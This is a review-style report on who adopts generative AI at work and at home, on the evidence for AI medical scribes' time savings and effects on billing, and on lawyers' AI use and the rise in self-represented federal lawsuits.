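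Henseke finds that exposure to AI was more likely to lead to use in countries where more workers regularly used computers and employers provided more training. Bick and colleagues, who studied Europe and the United States, instead found that employers' encouragement was the main predictor of the gap in adoption between countries. The two explanations are partly compatible, since an employer who trains staff is also encouraging them. But Henseke's data come from a period when more of the adoption was on workers' own initiative.

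Men used AI more than women in all of these studies, and Henseke found the gap concentrated in the most exposed occupations. Differences in occupation do not fully explain the gap. In a Danish study that Henseke discusses, Humlum and Vestergaard found that women in 11 highly exposed occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used generative AI for work. A gap remained even between colleagues in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks.

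Henseke also tested whether AI had changed what workers do. Because workers whose jobs were already changing may be the ones who try AI, the study compared people in similar occupations in countries with different adoption rates. It found no clear effect on workers' reports of losing old tasks or gaining new ones. With adoption at 12%, a small effect would have been hard to detect, but the result agrees with American firms' reports that they had changed nothing.

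### Differences among households

People who never use AI at work may still use it at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households had let Comscore, which measures internet audiences, track browsing on their home computers in return for free software and other rewards. Richer and younger households took up ChatGPT considerably faster than poorer and older ones, and the gap was widening when the data ended.

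Because the records begin before ChatGPT existed, the researchers could also estimate how useful it was likely to be to each household. They scored households by the share of their 2021 browsing that was on sites that did things a chatbot can do. A household one standard deviation above the average was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

The researchers estimated that households that took up ChatGPT spent far more time on leisure sites and about as much as before on productive tasks such as job searches and study, including time spent in ChatGPT. From this they inferred that ChatGPT had roughly doubled households' efficiency at productive online tasks. If they are right, poorer and older households are missing a substantial benefit. But productive browsing did not shrink, so the extra leisure browsing must have come out of time the software did not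 record, such as time on phones or away from screens. The researchers also could not see what the households produced, so their estimate depends heavily on their model of how people divide their time.

### Access, useful tasks or skill

People may not use AI because they lack access to it, because it would not help with what they do, or because they do not know how to use it. The distinction matters for efforts to spread the benefits, since a free licence will not help a roofer who has no use for AI.

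Lack of access is the weakest of these explanations for American households. Everyone in the Comscore panel had a computer and an internet connection, and ChatGPT had a free version throughout, yet use still differed by income and age. The panel does not cover phones, which may matter more to poorer households, so it could overstate the income gap. At work, access can be an obstacle. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers' restrictions were a leading barrier among Danish workers who did not use AI, especially men.

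Much of the difference in AI use between occupations and industries arises because some have few tasks that AI can usefully do. Exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could help with, predicted use in Korea, in Europe and among American households. It is probably the main reason information firms are almost three times as likely as retailers to use AI. Some firms that report no AI use may be making a sensible decision. But exposure scores are guesses about what a technology can do, and they go out of date as it improves. For example, a shop with no use for a chatbot that writes text may benefit from an agent that reorders stock.

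Tasks cannot explain why some people use AI and others who do the same work do not. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study covered occupations in which AI ought to help, and the barrier non-users mentioned most often was a need for training. Women were more likely than men to cite it, and were less sure that the tool would be useful. The 32-point gap between Korean workers in their twenties and their fifties, in the same occupations and with the same education, also suggests that skill or confidence matters. Someone who feels in need of training may lack confidence rather than skill, and an afternoon with a colleague may be enough.

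Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, puts much of the responsibility on employers. The essay groups together everything between having access to AI and getting value from it, including which tasks people choose and how they interact with the tool. Imas cites recent surveys in which encouragement from managers and training in the tools appear to be important. Those surveys share a weakness with the regressions on firms, since managers may encourage AI most where it is already working.

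If skill is the obstacle, specialised tools should narrow these gaps, because they supply the prompt and context. The hospital network that introduced Abridge offers some support for this, since nearly all of its doctors tried the scribe within fourteen months. But the doctors were all highly educated, had the same burdensome task, and got the tool from their employer. A fair test would give a specialised tool and a general assistant to workers of different ages and levels of schooling who do the same job, and compare who was still using each a year later.

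## AI note-taking in medicine: uptake, time saved and higher bills

AI scribes have better evidence than any other specialised tool. Hospital software logs how long doctors spend on each note, and nearly every American visit produces a bill, so researchers can track a scribe's effects without relying on memory. They have also run two randomised trials. The evidence is fairly consistent about how much time scribes save, but much less so about how much more work doctors then bill for, and why.

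### Which hospitals have scribes

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by two researchers at Emory University, covers the 2,784 American hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software, about 42% of all American hospitals. In June 2025, Epic's online marketplace for outside products listed 12 scribes. With Epic's permission, the researchers obtained the names of the hospital groups that had installed at least one of the 12 or were installing one, then matched the groups to individual hospitals by website address. By this count, 1,744 hospitals (62.6%) had adopted a scribe. Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations.

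This method avoids vague survey questions, but it can overstate adoption. It counts a hospital as an adopter if its parent group has begun installing a scribe anywhere, so a pilot at one clinic could add a dozen hospitals to the count. At the same time, it leaves out scribes that never passed through the marketplace, including any that doctors pay for themselves, and the 58% of hospitals that use other record systems. If none of those hospitals had a scribe, the national rate would be about 27%. The true rate is probably higher, but the Epic figures aren't enough to estimate how much higher.

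Doctors' answers suggest that use of AI note-taking tools is much lower than installation. The American Medical Association found that 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or billing codes in 2026, up from 21% in 2024, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office. A few doctors can also do most of the recording. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes an academic emergency department where doctors used an AI scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits, and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of those visits.

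The Emory researchers estimated how each characteristic of a hospital was related to adoption while holding the others constant:

| Characteristic | Estimated share with a scribe |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan area / elsewhere | 64.7% / 54.3% |
| Highest quarter by operating margin / lowest quarter | 67.6% / 58.0% |
| Highest quarter by workload per employee / lowest quarter | 73.1% / 61.7% |
| Non-profit / government-owned / for-profit | 70.2% / 45.0% / 28.8% |
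| South / Midwest | 69.5% / 54.9% |
| Extra federal funds for treating many poor patients / none | 64.3% / 57.8% |

Money seems to matter, since adoption was about ten points higher at hospitals with healthy margins than at those with the weakest. But it was also slightly higher at hospitals that treat many poor patients than at the rest, and the widest gap was between types of owner. The ownership gap may be less reliable than it looks, because the sample had only about 330 for-profit hospitals and many such hospitals belong to large chains. The researchers assigned adoption by group, so one chain's decision could have changed the figure substantially.

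GAO lists cost, technical support and training as barriers for poorly funded hospitals, clinics and small practices. For some of them, the licence is probably not the main cost. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, offers a free scribe to verified American clinicians, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). But the scribe doesn't link directly to the patient's record, so clinicians in a small practice would still have to move each note across, which makes it less convenient.

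### What the randomised trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, from November 2024 to early January 2025. One group got the AI scribe DAX Copilot, another got a scribe called Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the third group (plausible range: 17.2% to 1.8% less). DAX users spent 1.7% less, which could easily be chance (plausible range: 9.4% less to 5.9% more). The two ranges overlap a good deal, so the trial does not establish that Nabla is the better product.

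Nabla's users cut their writing time by about 41 seconds, but doctors in the control group, who had no scribe, also cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits*. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made the software's effect look nearly twice as large as it was.

Doctors also used the scribes in only a minority of visits, 29.5% for Nabla and 33.5% for DAX. If all of Nabla's savings came from the visits in which doctors used it, it cut writing time in those visits by roughly a third. It might not save as much in other visits, because doctors presumably used it where they expected it to help.

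The other trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), tested Abridge on 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin. Researchers randomly assigned them to start using the tool in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Participants had to be willing to use the scribe, complete the training and see at least 20 patients a week. These conditions probably help explain why the typical participant used it for 71% of notes, more than double the rate in Los Angeles.

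Wisconsin's clinicians spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. They also seemed to work less in the evenings, but this result disappeared when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of observations. Those extremes came from scaling everyone's time to an eight-hour day. For example, a doctor who held a one-hour clinic and spent an hour on notes that evening would be recorded as doing eight hours of unpaid evening work. Singh's *First RCTs of AI Scribing Tech on Clinician Outcomes* reports savings of 7 to 22 minutes a day across both trials and all three products.

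### Why doctors feel better than the clock suggests

Clinicians in both trials reported less exhaustion. At Wisconsin the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed afterwards said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the software away.

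Studies with weaker designs have found larger effects. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians at six health systems before they started using Abridge and again 30 days later. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no comparison group, and only 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys. Abridge distributed the surveys at five of the six systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the questions in the second survey began with the words "With Abridge". Some of the co-authors worked for the company, although independent researchers did the analysis. Participants may well have felt better, but the survey design also encouraged favourable answers.

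A systematic review from August 2026, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found moderate-certainty evidence that the tools lighten mental workload and low-certainty evidence that they reduce burnout. All the evidence came from volunteers who adopted the tools early.

A few minutes a day seem too little to explain the change in mood. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, makes this point in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. Part of the explanation may be that a doctor who doesn't have to remember everything can listen properly. The Wisconsin interviewees described lower stress and more attention to the patient, and 20 patients interviewed there also found their clinicians more attentive. (The researchers had invited 856 patients, so the 20 who took part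 may have been unusually pleased.)

### Time and visits at five academic centres

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) is the largest study of how AI scribes affect clinicians' time. It pooled records from five academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, and used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who received access with 6,772 who did not. It counted everyone with access as an adopter, even those who never used the tool.

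For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a fall of 10%. Their total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, which is only 3% because doctors also use the system for other work. Work outside scheduled hours fell by about three minutes. This was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was in some alternative versions, so a small reduction is possible.

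| Group of adopters | Less documentation per eight patient hours | Extra visits per week |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 minutes | 0.49 |
| Primary care | 26.9 minutes | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 minutes | 0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 minutes | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 minutes | 1.02 |
| Used it less, or amount of use unknown | 9.8 minutes | 0.20 (not significant) |

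Primary care doctors saved the most time but did not see significantly more patients, while medical specialists saved less than half as much time and did see more. Saving time on notes evidently does not automatically lead to more visits, and none of the five institutions required doctors with a scribe to book extra patients. The results for heavy users are harder to interpret, because the scribe may help doctors more when they use it more, or the doctors it helps most may choose to use it more.

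The extra half-visit a week associated with the scribes reflects a smaller decline in visits. In the unadjusted figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others.

These studies mostly compare AI scribes with clinicians who wrote their own notes. In an emergency department pilot covered by the review of emergency medicine, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Replacing human scribes may still save the employer money. As AI use spread at Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, typically people listening in remotely, fell from 250 to 35. The health system's costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped. The human scribes lose their work, and doctors may end up doing slightly more writing.

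### How one study can find 20% and another under 2%

Visits rose by 1.7% in the JAMA study. Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 doctors at the six-hospital network that adopted Abridge and reported a rise in output of about 21%. The two figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Aslim and colleagues measured work relative value units, which American health systems use to express how much work a service involves. A short, simple office visit is worth 1.30 units, and a long, complex one is worth 2.80. Doctors had averaged 226.8 units a month, and the paper reports that access to the scribe added about 35 units, or 21%. However, 35 is only about 15% of 226.8, and the paper does not explain the difference. Units can rise because doctors see more patients, take on harder cases, or describe the same cases more fully, and a count of visits captures only the first of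 these.

In the study from the University of California, San Francisco, billed work rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%. Roughly half of the increase in billed work therefore came from extra visits, and the rest came from more work billed per visit.

The studies also differ in setting and length. The JAMA study covered ambulatory clinicians at academic centres, who see relatively few patients, and its most reliable estimates stop five months after adoption. Aslim and colleagues followed a whole network, including its affiliate hospitals, for a year. The increases in visits are not very far apart, at five or six a month for the network's doctors and about four for the heavy users in the JAMA study.

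Selection is a less satisfying explanation. Doctors opted in at four of the five academic systems, whereas Aslim and colleagues estimated the effect on everyone who was given access. Volunteers would normally be expected to gain more from a tool, so the JAMA figure should have been higher. Some of them, however, may have wanted to shorten their day rather than fit more work into it. About three-quarters of the comparison group also came from Mass General Brigham, but leaving that institution out did not change the overall findings.

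These differences mean the two percentages need not contradict each other, but a gain of 35 units is still hard to believe. Aslim and colleagues report five or six more visits a month, about three of them complex. Even if each complex visit is worth 2.80 units and each of the others 1.30, the extra visits would add roughly 12 units. The other 23 must come from work that the visit counts do not capture, such as procedures, or from error.

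The increase also looks large for how often the doctors used the scribe. They made an average of 29 notes a month with it, so 35 extra units a month would mean about 1.2 per note, nearly the value of an entire short visit. UCSF's increase was less than a quarter as large, at about eight units a month. Aslim and colleagues plan a fuller analysis of the network's records, and their estimate of the value of scribes to the whole country ranges from $1.6 million to $1 billion. Until that analysis appears, UCSF's 5.8% is probably a better guide to what a hospital should expect, although it too comes from volunteers at a single institution.

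The financial gains are modest. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that an AI scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician from office visits, at the rates paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. That covers the price of the cheapest commercial scribes but not the most expensive.

### From a fuller note to a higher premium

American doctors bill most office visits on a scale from level 1 to level 5, depending on how long the visit took or how complex the medical decisions were. For example, a patient with diabetes might come in about a sore knee and mention that her blood sugar has been high, so the doctor also adjusts her medicine. If the doctor types the note that evening, it might cover only the knee, and the visit would be billed as level 3. An AI scribe records the whole conversation, so its draft would include the diabetes too, and the visit would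 qualify as level 4.

The higher level might pay $30 more. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* gives $10 to $40 as the typical difference between codes. The clinic receives the money, and the doctor may get some of it through a bonus for billed units. If the patient has not yet met her deductible, the amount she must pay each year before her insurance starts, she pays the $30 herself. Otherwise her insurer pays. Ten such visits a month add $3,600 a year to a doctor's bills. When thousands of doctors do the same, insurers raise premiums, which employers and workers pay.

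Medicare Advantage works differently. The government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each older person they cover, and the amount rises with the illnesses in the person's record. Dai and colleagues describe a Texas cancer practice where the number of diagnoses documented per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. When added diagnoses raise a Medicare Advantage payment, taxpayers fund the increase, the insurer receives it, and the doctor gains only if the insurer has agreed to share it.

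Dai and colleagues argue that as free products make plain transcription cheap, vendors compete on what happens after the transcript, including support for billing. When Ambience Healthcare announced new funding in July 2025, it advertised its scribe's effect on "revenue-cycle performance". Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) cites a case study of another scribe, Suki, that reported revenue gains of up to $1,000 a month per provider.

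Insurers are pushing back against higher bills. In October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This gives doctors a reason to document even more, which software lets them do with almost no extra effort. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told Axios that AI was putting the system's adversarial processes "on steroids".

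### Do the codes reflect the care?

Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher bills reflect care that doctors delivered. They suggest that busy doctors used to leave things out of their notes and so billed for less than they had done, and that doctors with time to spare may also accept harder cases. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither against recordings or treatment. When they present the result, they write that the shift "need not indicate upcoding" (billing for more than the visit justifies), but in their conclusion they state as fact that it reflects care delivered.

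Their argument also weakens their main finding. If doctors were already treating the diabetes but not writing it down, the extra units for those visits are not extra output, because the patient gets the same care and somebody pays more for it. Only the additional visits, and any harder cases that doctors would otherwise have turned away, are real gains in productivity.

Blue Health Intelligence, the analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, estimated that more aggressive billing practices enabled by AI had added about $2.3 billion to health spending, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. It attributed about $663 million of that to hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient care.

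Its most specific evidence concerns childbirth, where hospitals sharply increased their use of a code for anaemia caused by blood loss, although many of the women never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The increase added about $22 million in spending between 2023 and 2024. Diagnoses without treatment are a good reason for suspicion, but the link to AI is weaker. Luke Chalker of Blue Health Intelligence said the rise came in sudden steps, differed between hospitals in ways that patients' health could not explain, and coincided with the arrival of AI scribes. But hospitals also use other software to suggest codes, and this account gives no evidence that a scribe wrote the notes in question.

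The $1.67 billion also looks too large for scribes alone. At UCSF's gain of about $3,000 a year per doctor, it would take around 550,000 doctors to produce it, roughly half the doctors in the country. Only 28% of clinicians in the American Medical Association's survey used AI for notes or codes. UCSF based its figure on Medicare rates, and private insurers pay more, so fewer doctors would be enough. But some of UCSF's gain came from additional visits, which are not overbilling.

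Trilliant Health, a market research company, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels (4 and 5) rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. But most of those years came before scribes were common, the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, and the analysis had no comparison group. Trilliant's earlier work found that across doctors' offices in general, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems would therefore probably have happened without AI.

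Hospitals, doctors, vendors and insurers all have a financial stake in this dispute. Hospitals and doctors collect the higher payments, and vendors increasingly use the promise of those payments to sell their products. Insurers want to pay less for office visits, but many also sell Medicare Advantage plans, which earn more when notes list more diagnoses. Aslim and colleagues are academics, but they relied on Abridge and the hospital network for their data. Pearson told Axios in April 2026 that there were not yet good figures for 2025, the year in which her institute's working group of insurers and providers had particularly noticed the increase.

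### Telling better records from overbilling

Two reassuring findings about billing are weak evidence, because both measures reward thorough documentation, which is what a scribe produces. At UCSF, insurers did not reject more claims from doctors who used scribes. At Wisconsin, researchers scored 6,110 notes from 0 to 10 for how well they supported the diagnoses billed, and AI-drafted notes averaged 6.87, against 5.94 for notes that people wrote. A note can fully support its billing code and still mention a problem that the doctor barely considered.

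A better test would have professional coders listen to recordings of a random sample of visits and decide what billing level each one deserved, without knowing whether the doctor had used a scribe. If the bills for scribed visits matched the coders' decisions while the bills for other visits were too low, the scribes would be correcting existing under-billing. If the bills for scribed visits were higher than the coders thought justified, that would be overbilling. Visits without a scribe would also need to be recorded for comparison.

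Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Trilliant Health argues that recordings should make fraud easy to detect, and that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among vendors or doctors. But a vendor could raise bills everywhere by adjusting its prompts to draw out more billable detail, without any doctor intending it. The recordings may also be unavailable for audits. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied deletes them after 30 days, and GAO warns that some tools may not store them at all. Keeping them longer would make audits possible but would somewhat reduce patients' privacy.

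Another check is whether treatment rises along with diagnoses. Newly recorded illnesses should lead to prescriptions, tests or follow-up appointments at about the same rate as they did before scribes arrived. If diagnoses rise but treatment doesn't, the extra codes probably don't reflect extra care. This check is imperfect, because a doctor can reasonably discuss a condition and decide not to treat it.

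The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial with bills as its main outcome. Lukac and colleagues used writing time as theirs, and Afshar and Baumann used well-being. If scribes were assigned to doctors at random, patients of doctors with and without them should be equally ill on average, so sicker patients could not explain a rise in billing levels. With an audit of the recordings, such a trial could distinguish between additional visits, harder cases, fuller notes and exaggeration as causes of higher bills.

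Even accurate notes could raise spending, because payers set their current fees when doctors routinely left things out. If complete notes become normal, the same care will cost more unless the fees or the rules change, and Allison Oakes of Trilliant Health suggested to TechTarget that they might need to. Lower fees would keep total spending down, but they would apply to everyone. Hospitals without an AI scribe would then receive less for each visit without ever having had the temporarily higher payments. As of mid-2025, those hospitals were more often outside cities and short of money.

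## Legal AI for lawyers and for people without one

Most of the evidence on lawyers' use of AI comes from surveys, many run by companies that sell software to law firms. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on doctors, because hospitals can log how long doctors spend writing. The best legal data concern people without a lawyer. American federal courts record who files each lawsuit and how it ends, so researchers can see what changed after ChatGPT gave people a cheap way to draft legal documents.

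### What lawyers use

8am, which sells billing and case-management software to law firms, surveyed more than 1,300 people in legal work in autumn 2025 for its *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026). Of these, 69% used general assistants for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 42% used specialised legal tools. Firms lagged behind their staff, as in other professions. According to the legal technology blog LawSites, 46% of firms had adopted general assistants and 34% had adopted specialised tools. Some coverage, including ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training*, gives the 34% as the share of firms that have adopted any AI, which makes firms look further behind than they are.

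The survey mostly covers small practices, since 83% of respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. The State Bar of Texas, which doesn't sell legal AI products, reports similar results. Its *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) found that 62% of Texas lawyers used AI, up from 30% in 2024. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel, the most popular legal products.

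In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey of 512 lawyers, 46% of those at firms with at least 100 lawyers used AI, compared with 30% at firms of 10 to 49 and 18% of solo lawyers, according to LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). Clio, another seller of legal software, has since put the rate among solo lawyers at 71%. Much of that increase is probably real, given the Texas results, but the Bar Association didn't define "artificial intelligence" and many of Clio's respondents were its own customers.

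Surveys disagree about whether the use of specialised tools is growing. 8am found that it doubled in a year, from 21% to 42%. According to the legal website 2Civility, Clio found that it fell from 58% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The two latest figures are close, so they are more believable than either trend.

Large firms use specialised tools much more. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology had such tools in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). The International Legal Technology Association asked more than 500 member firms which AI tools they were using or exploring, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, gives the results by size:

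| Tool | Type | All firms | Under 50 lawyers | 700 or more lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | General | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude | General | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| CoCounsel | Legal | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Harvey | Legal | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Legora | Legal | 16% | 6% | 47% |

Small firms were less likely than the largest to name Harvey and Legora but almost as likely to name CoCounsel, so size does not keep them away from every specialised tool. "Exploring" is also a broad term, and most firms that named Claude seem to have still been testing it.

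Price may be one reason for the gap. An American Bar Association task force warned of a division between technology "haves" and "have-nots", with the most advanced legal tools too expensive for many small firms, according to Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025). But in 8am's survey, only 24% called cost a significant barrier, compared with 46% for data security. Some small firms may never have asked for a price, and others may have little use for a product designed for big corporate deals.

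### Does the legal tool do better work?

A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared the two kinds of tool. The researchers gave 127 American law students six tasks of the sort junior lawyers do, such as analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and drafting a persuasive letter. Students worked without AI, with OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a specialised tool that looks up legal sources before it answers.

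Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity, or output for the time spent, rose on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The general model, o1-preview, improved the depth of analysis more, but its users also handed in more invented material, such as cases that do not exist. Students with Vincent made about as many of these errors as students without AI.

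The specialised tool was therefore safer but not faster. Safety matters a good deal to lawyers, because an invented citation can lead to a fine or public embarrassment. In 2025, courts issued at least 160 orders that punished or threatened to punish lawyers for such material, and most involved small firms, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. Small firms' heavier reliance on general assistants may be part of the reason, but most law firms are small, so they would probably account for most of the orders anyway.

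The trial is of limited use for deciding which software to buy now. The participants were students without clients, and OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview. General assistants can now also search for sources, which was Vincent's main advantage. The trial also did not test people without legal training.

### Why small firms report less extra revenue

Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* announced a survey of nearly 3,000 legal professionals, 1,202 of them Clio customers. It found that most solo lawyers and small firms relied on general assistants, while larger firms were much more likely to use specialised ones. Larger firms were also more likely to report that AI had increased their revenue:

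| | Solo | Small | Mid-sized | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has increased revenue | 32% | 31% | 39% | Nearly 60% |
| No change to pricing because of AI | 86% | 78% | 51% | 46% |

Clio concludes that small firms should adopt specialised legal AI and charge flat fees. It has a commercial interest in the first recommendation because it bought the maker of Vincent AI for $1 billion in 2025.

The gap does not show that better tools or different prices caused the extra revenue. Large firms differ from small ones in clients, staff, marketing and most other things that affect income, and, as with the firms in the Census Bureau's survey, growth may have paid for the AI rather than come from it. The revenue gains are also respondents' opinions. Clio's respondents included paralegals and administrators, who may not know much about a large firm's accounts, whereas a solo lawyer knows what came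 in last year. The size of the gap also depends on whom the percentages cover. If the 32% refers to all solo lawyers, including the 29% who do not use AI, then about 45% of solo AI users reported more revenue.

Clio's explanation for the low figures is still reasonable. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour earns $1,500 for a five-hour job. If AI cuts the job to one hour, she earns $300 and needs four more hours of paying work to make up the difference. With a flat fee, she would still earn $1,500 for the shorter job, at least until competitors lowered their prices. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) calls this effect of hourly billing an "unplanned discount".

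Solo lawyers are recording more hours, whereas we would expect fewer if this were happening on a large scale. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, reports that they recorded nearly 9% more hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, based on 8am's billing records from more than 60,000 mostly American firms. They billed a slightly smaller share of those hours, 69% instead of 70%, but still billed about 7% more hours overall. Monthly billings rose by 5% to 8% over the year, mostly without higher rates.

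Solo lawyers may have filled the time AI saved with new work, or kept better track of their hours. The records do not show which firms use AI, but they suggest that small firms are not losing income overall.

Flat fees are not spreading in these records either. They made up 15% of invoices, down from 16% a year earlier, and their use seems to depend on the type of work. Traffic lawyers charged flat fees on 87.7% of their invoices, and family lawyers on 2.8%. A speeding ticket takes a predictable amount of work, while a custody dispute can last a month or two years. If they switched to flat fees, many small firms would take on the risk of a case running long, which clients bear now.

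### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented ("pro se") party stayed at about 11% for nearly two decades, then rose from 11.4% in fiscal year 2023 (which ended that September) to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

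The number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed, so the totals show no sign that lawyers lost much work to self-representation. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number roughly doubled from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly.

The rise was concentrated in cases that start with a fairly standard document, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases. The share hardly moved in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy explain this with a simple model. Let V be what a lawyer is worth to a particular litigant, counting both the better expected result and the effort saved, and let p be the lawyer's price. The litigant hires the lawyer if V is at least p. AI makes it easier to do the work oneself, which lowers V by some amount a. The people who now go without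 a lawyer are those whose V used to lie between p and p + a, so the self-represented share rises by

F(p + a) − F(p) ≈ a × f(p)

where F(p) is the share of litigants for whom a lawyer is worth less than p, and f(p) measures how many are close to the dividing line. Few patent owners are close to it, because a lawyer is worth far more to them than the fee. Many people with a civil rights complaint are.

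To test this, the researchers split 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how common self-representation was before AI. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks, because any other cause that raised self-representation by the same proportion everywhere would also have raised it by more percentage points where it was already high.

Figures on court activity suggest that something like this happened. The researchers counted docket entries, the motions, responses and orders that a court logs in each case. Dividing the entries per court by the entries per case gives a rough number of cases. By the spring of 2025, that number was about 88% above its pre-AI average for simple cases and about 80% above it for complex ones. Simple and complex cases differed more clearly in what people did after filing, as entries per case rose by 48% in simple cases and hardly at all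 in complex ones.

### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy state that they have not shown cause and effect. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the only comparison is with earlier years. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still rely too heavily on AI as the explanation and neglect the economy and politics.

The economic argument is that household debt and late payments have been rising since 2021, and that people who cannot pay their bills get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. This does not explain the growth in plaintiffs, because people sued over debts are defendants. Hardship can also produce plaintiffs, however, such as a worker who loses a job and sues for discrimination. Georgetown Law also points to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when, on its reading of Shah and Levy's data, the self-represented share rose from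 10% to 14%. If that reading is right, an economic shock could explain most of the recent rise, but Shah and Levy contradict it by describing the share as stable throughout. In any case, unemployment reached 10% in 2009 but stayed below 5% in fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

Georgetown Law adds that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. That rise was a recovery from the pandemic and included cases with lawyers. The self-represented share was flat until 2023. *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson's separate study of about 2.8 million federal cases, estimates that the share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

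The political argument is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the new American administration cut back the agencies that sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October. People who could no longer count on the government may have gone to court themselves, and civil rights and consumer cases are among those that grew most. But the timing fits only part of the rise, because more than half of the increase in the self-represented share had already happened by September 2024. Measured in number of cases, slightly more than half of the increase came in the following year.

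Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023. The flagged share then rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025, and reached 18% in the first months of 2026.

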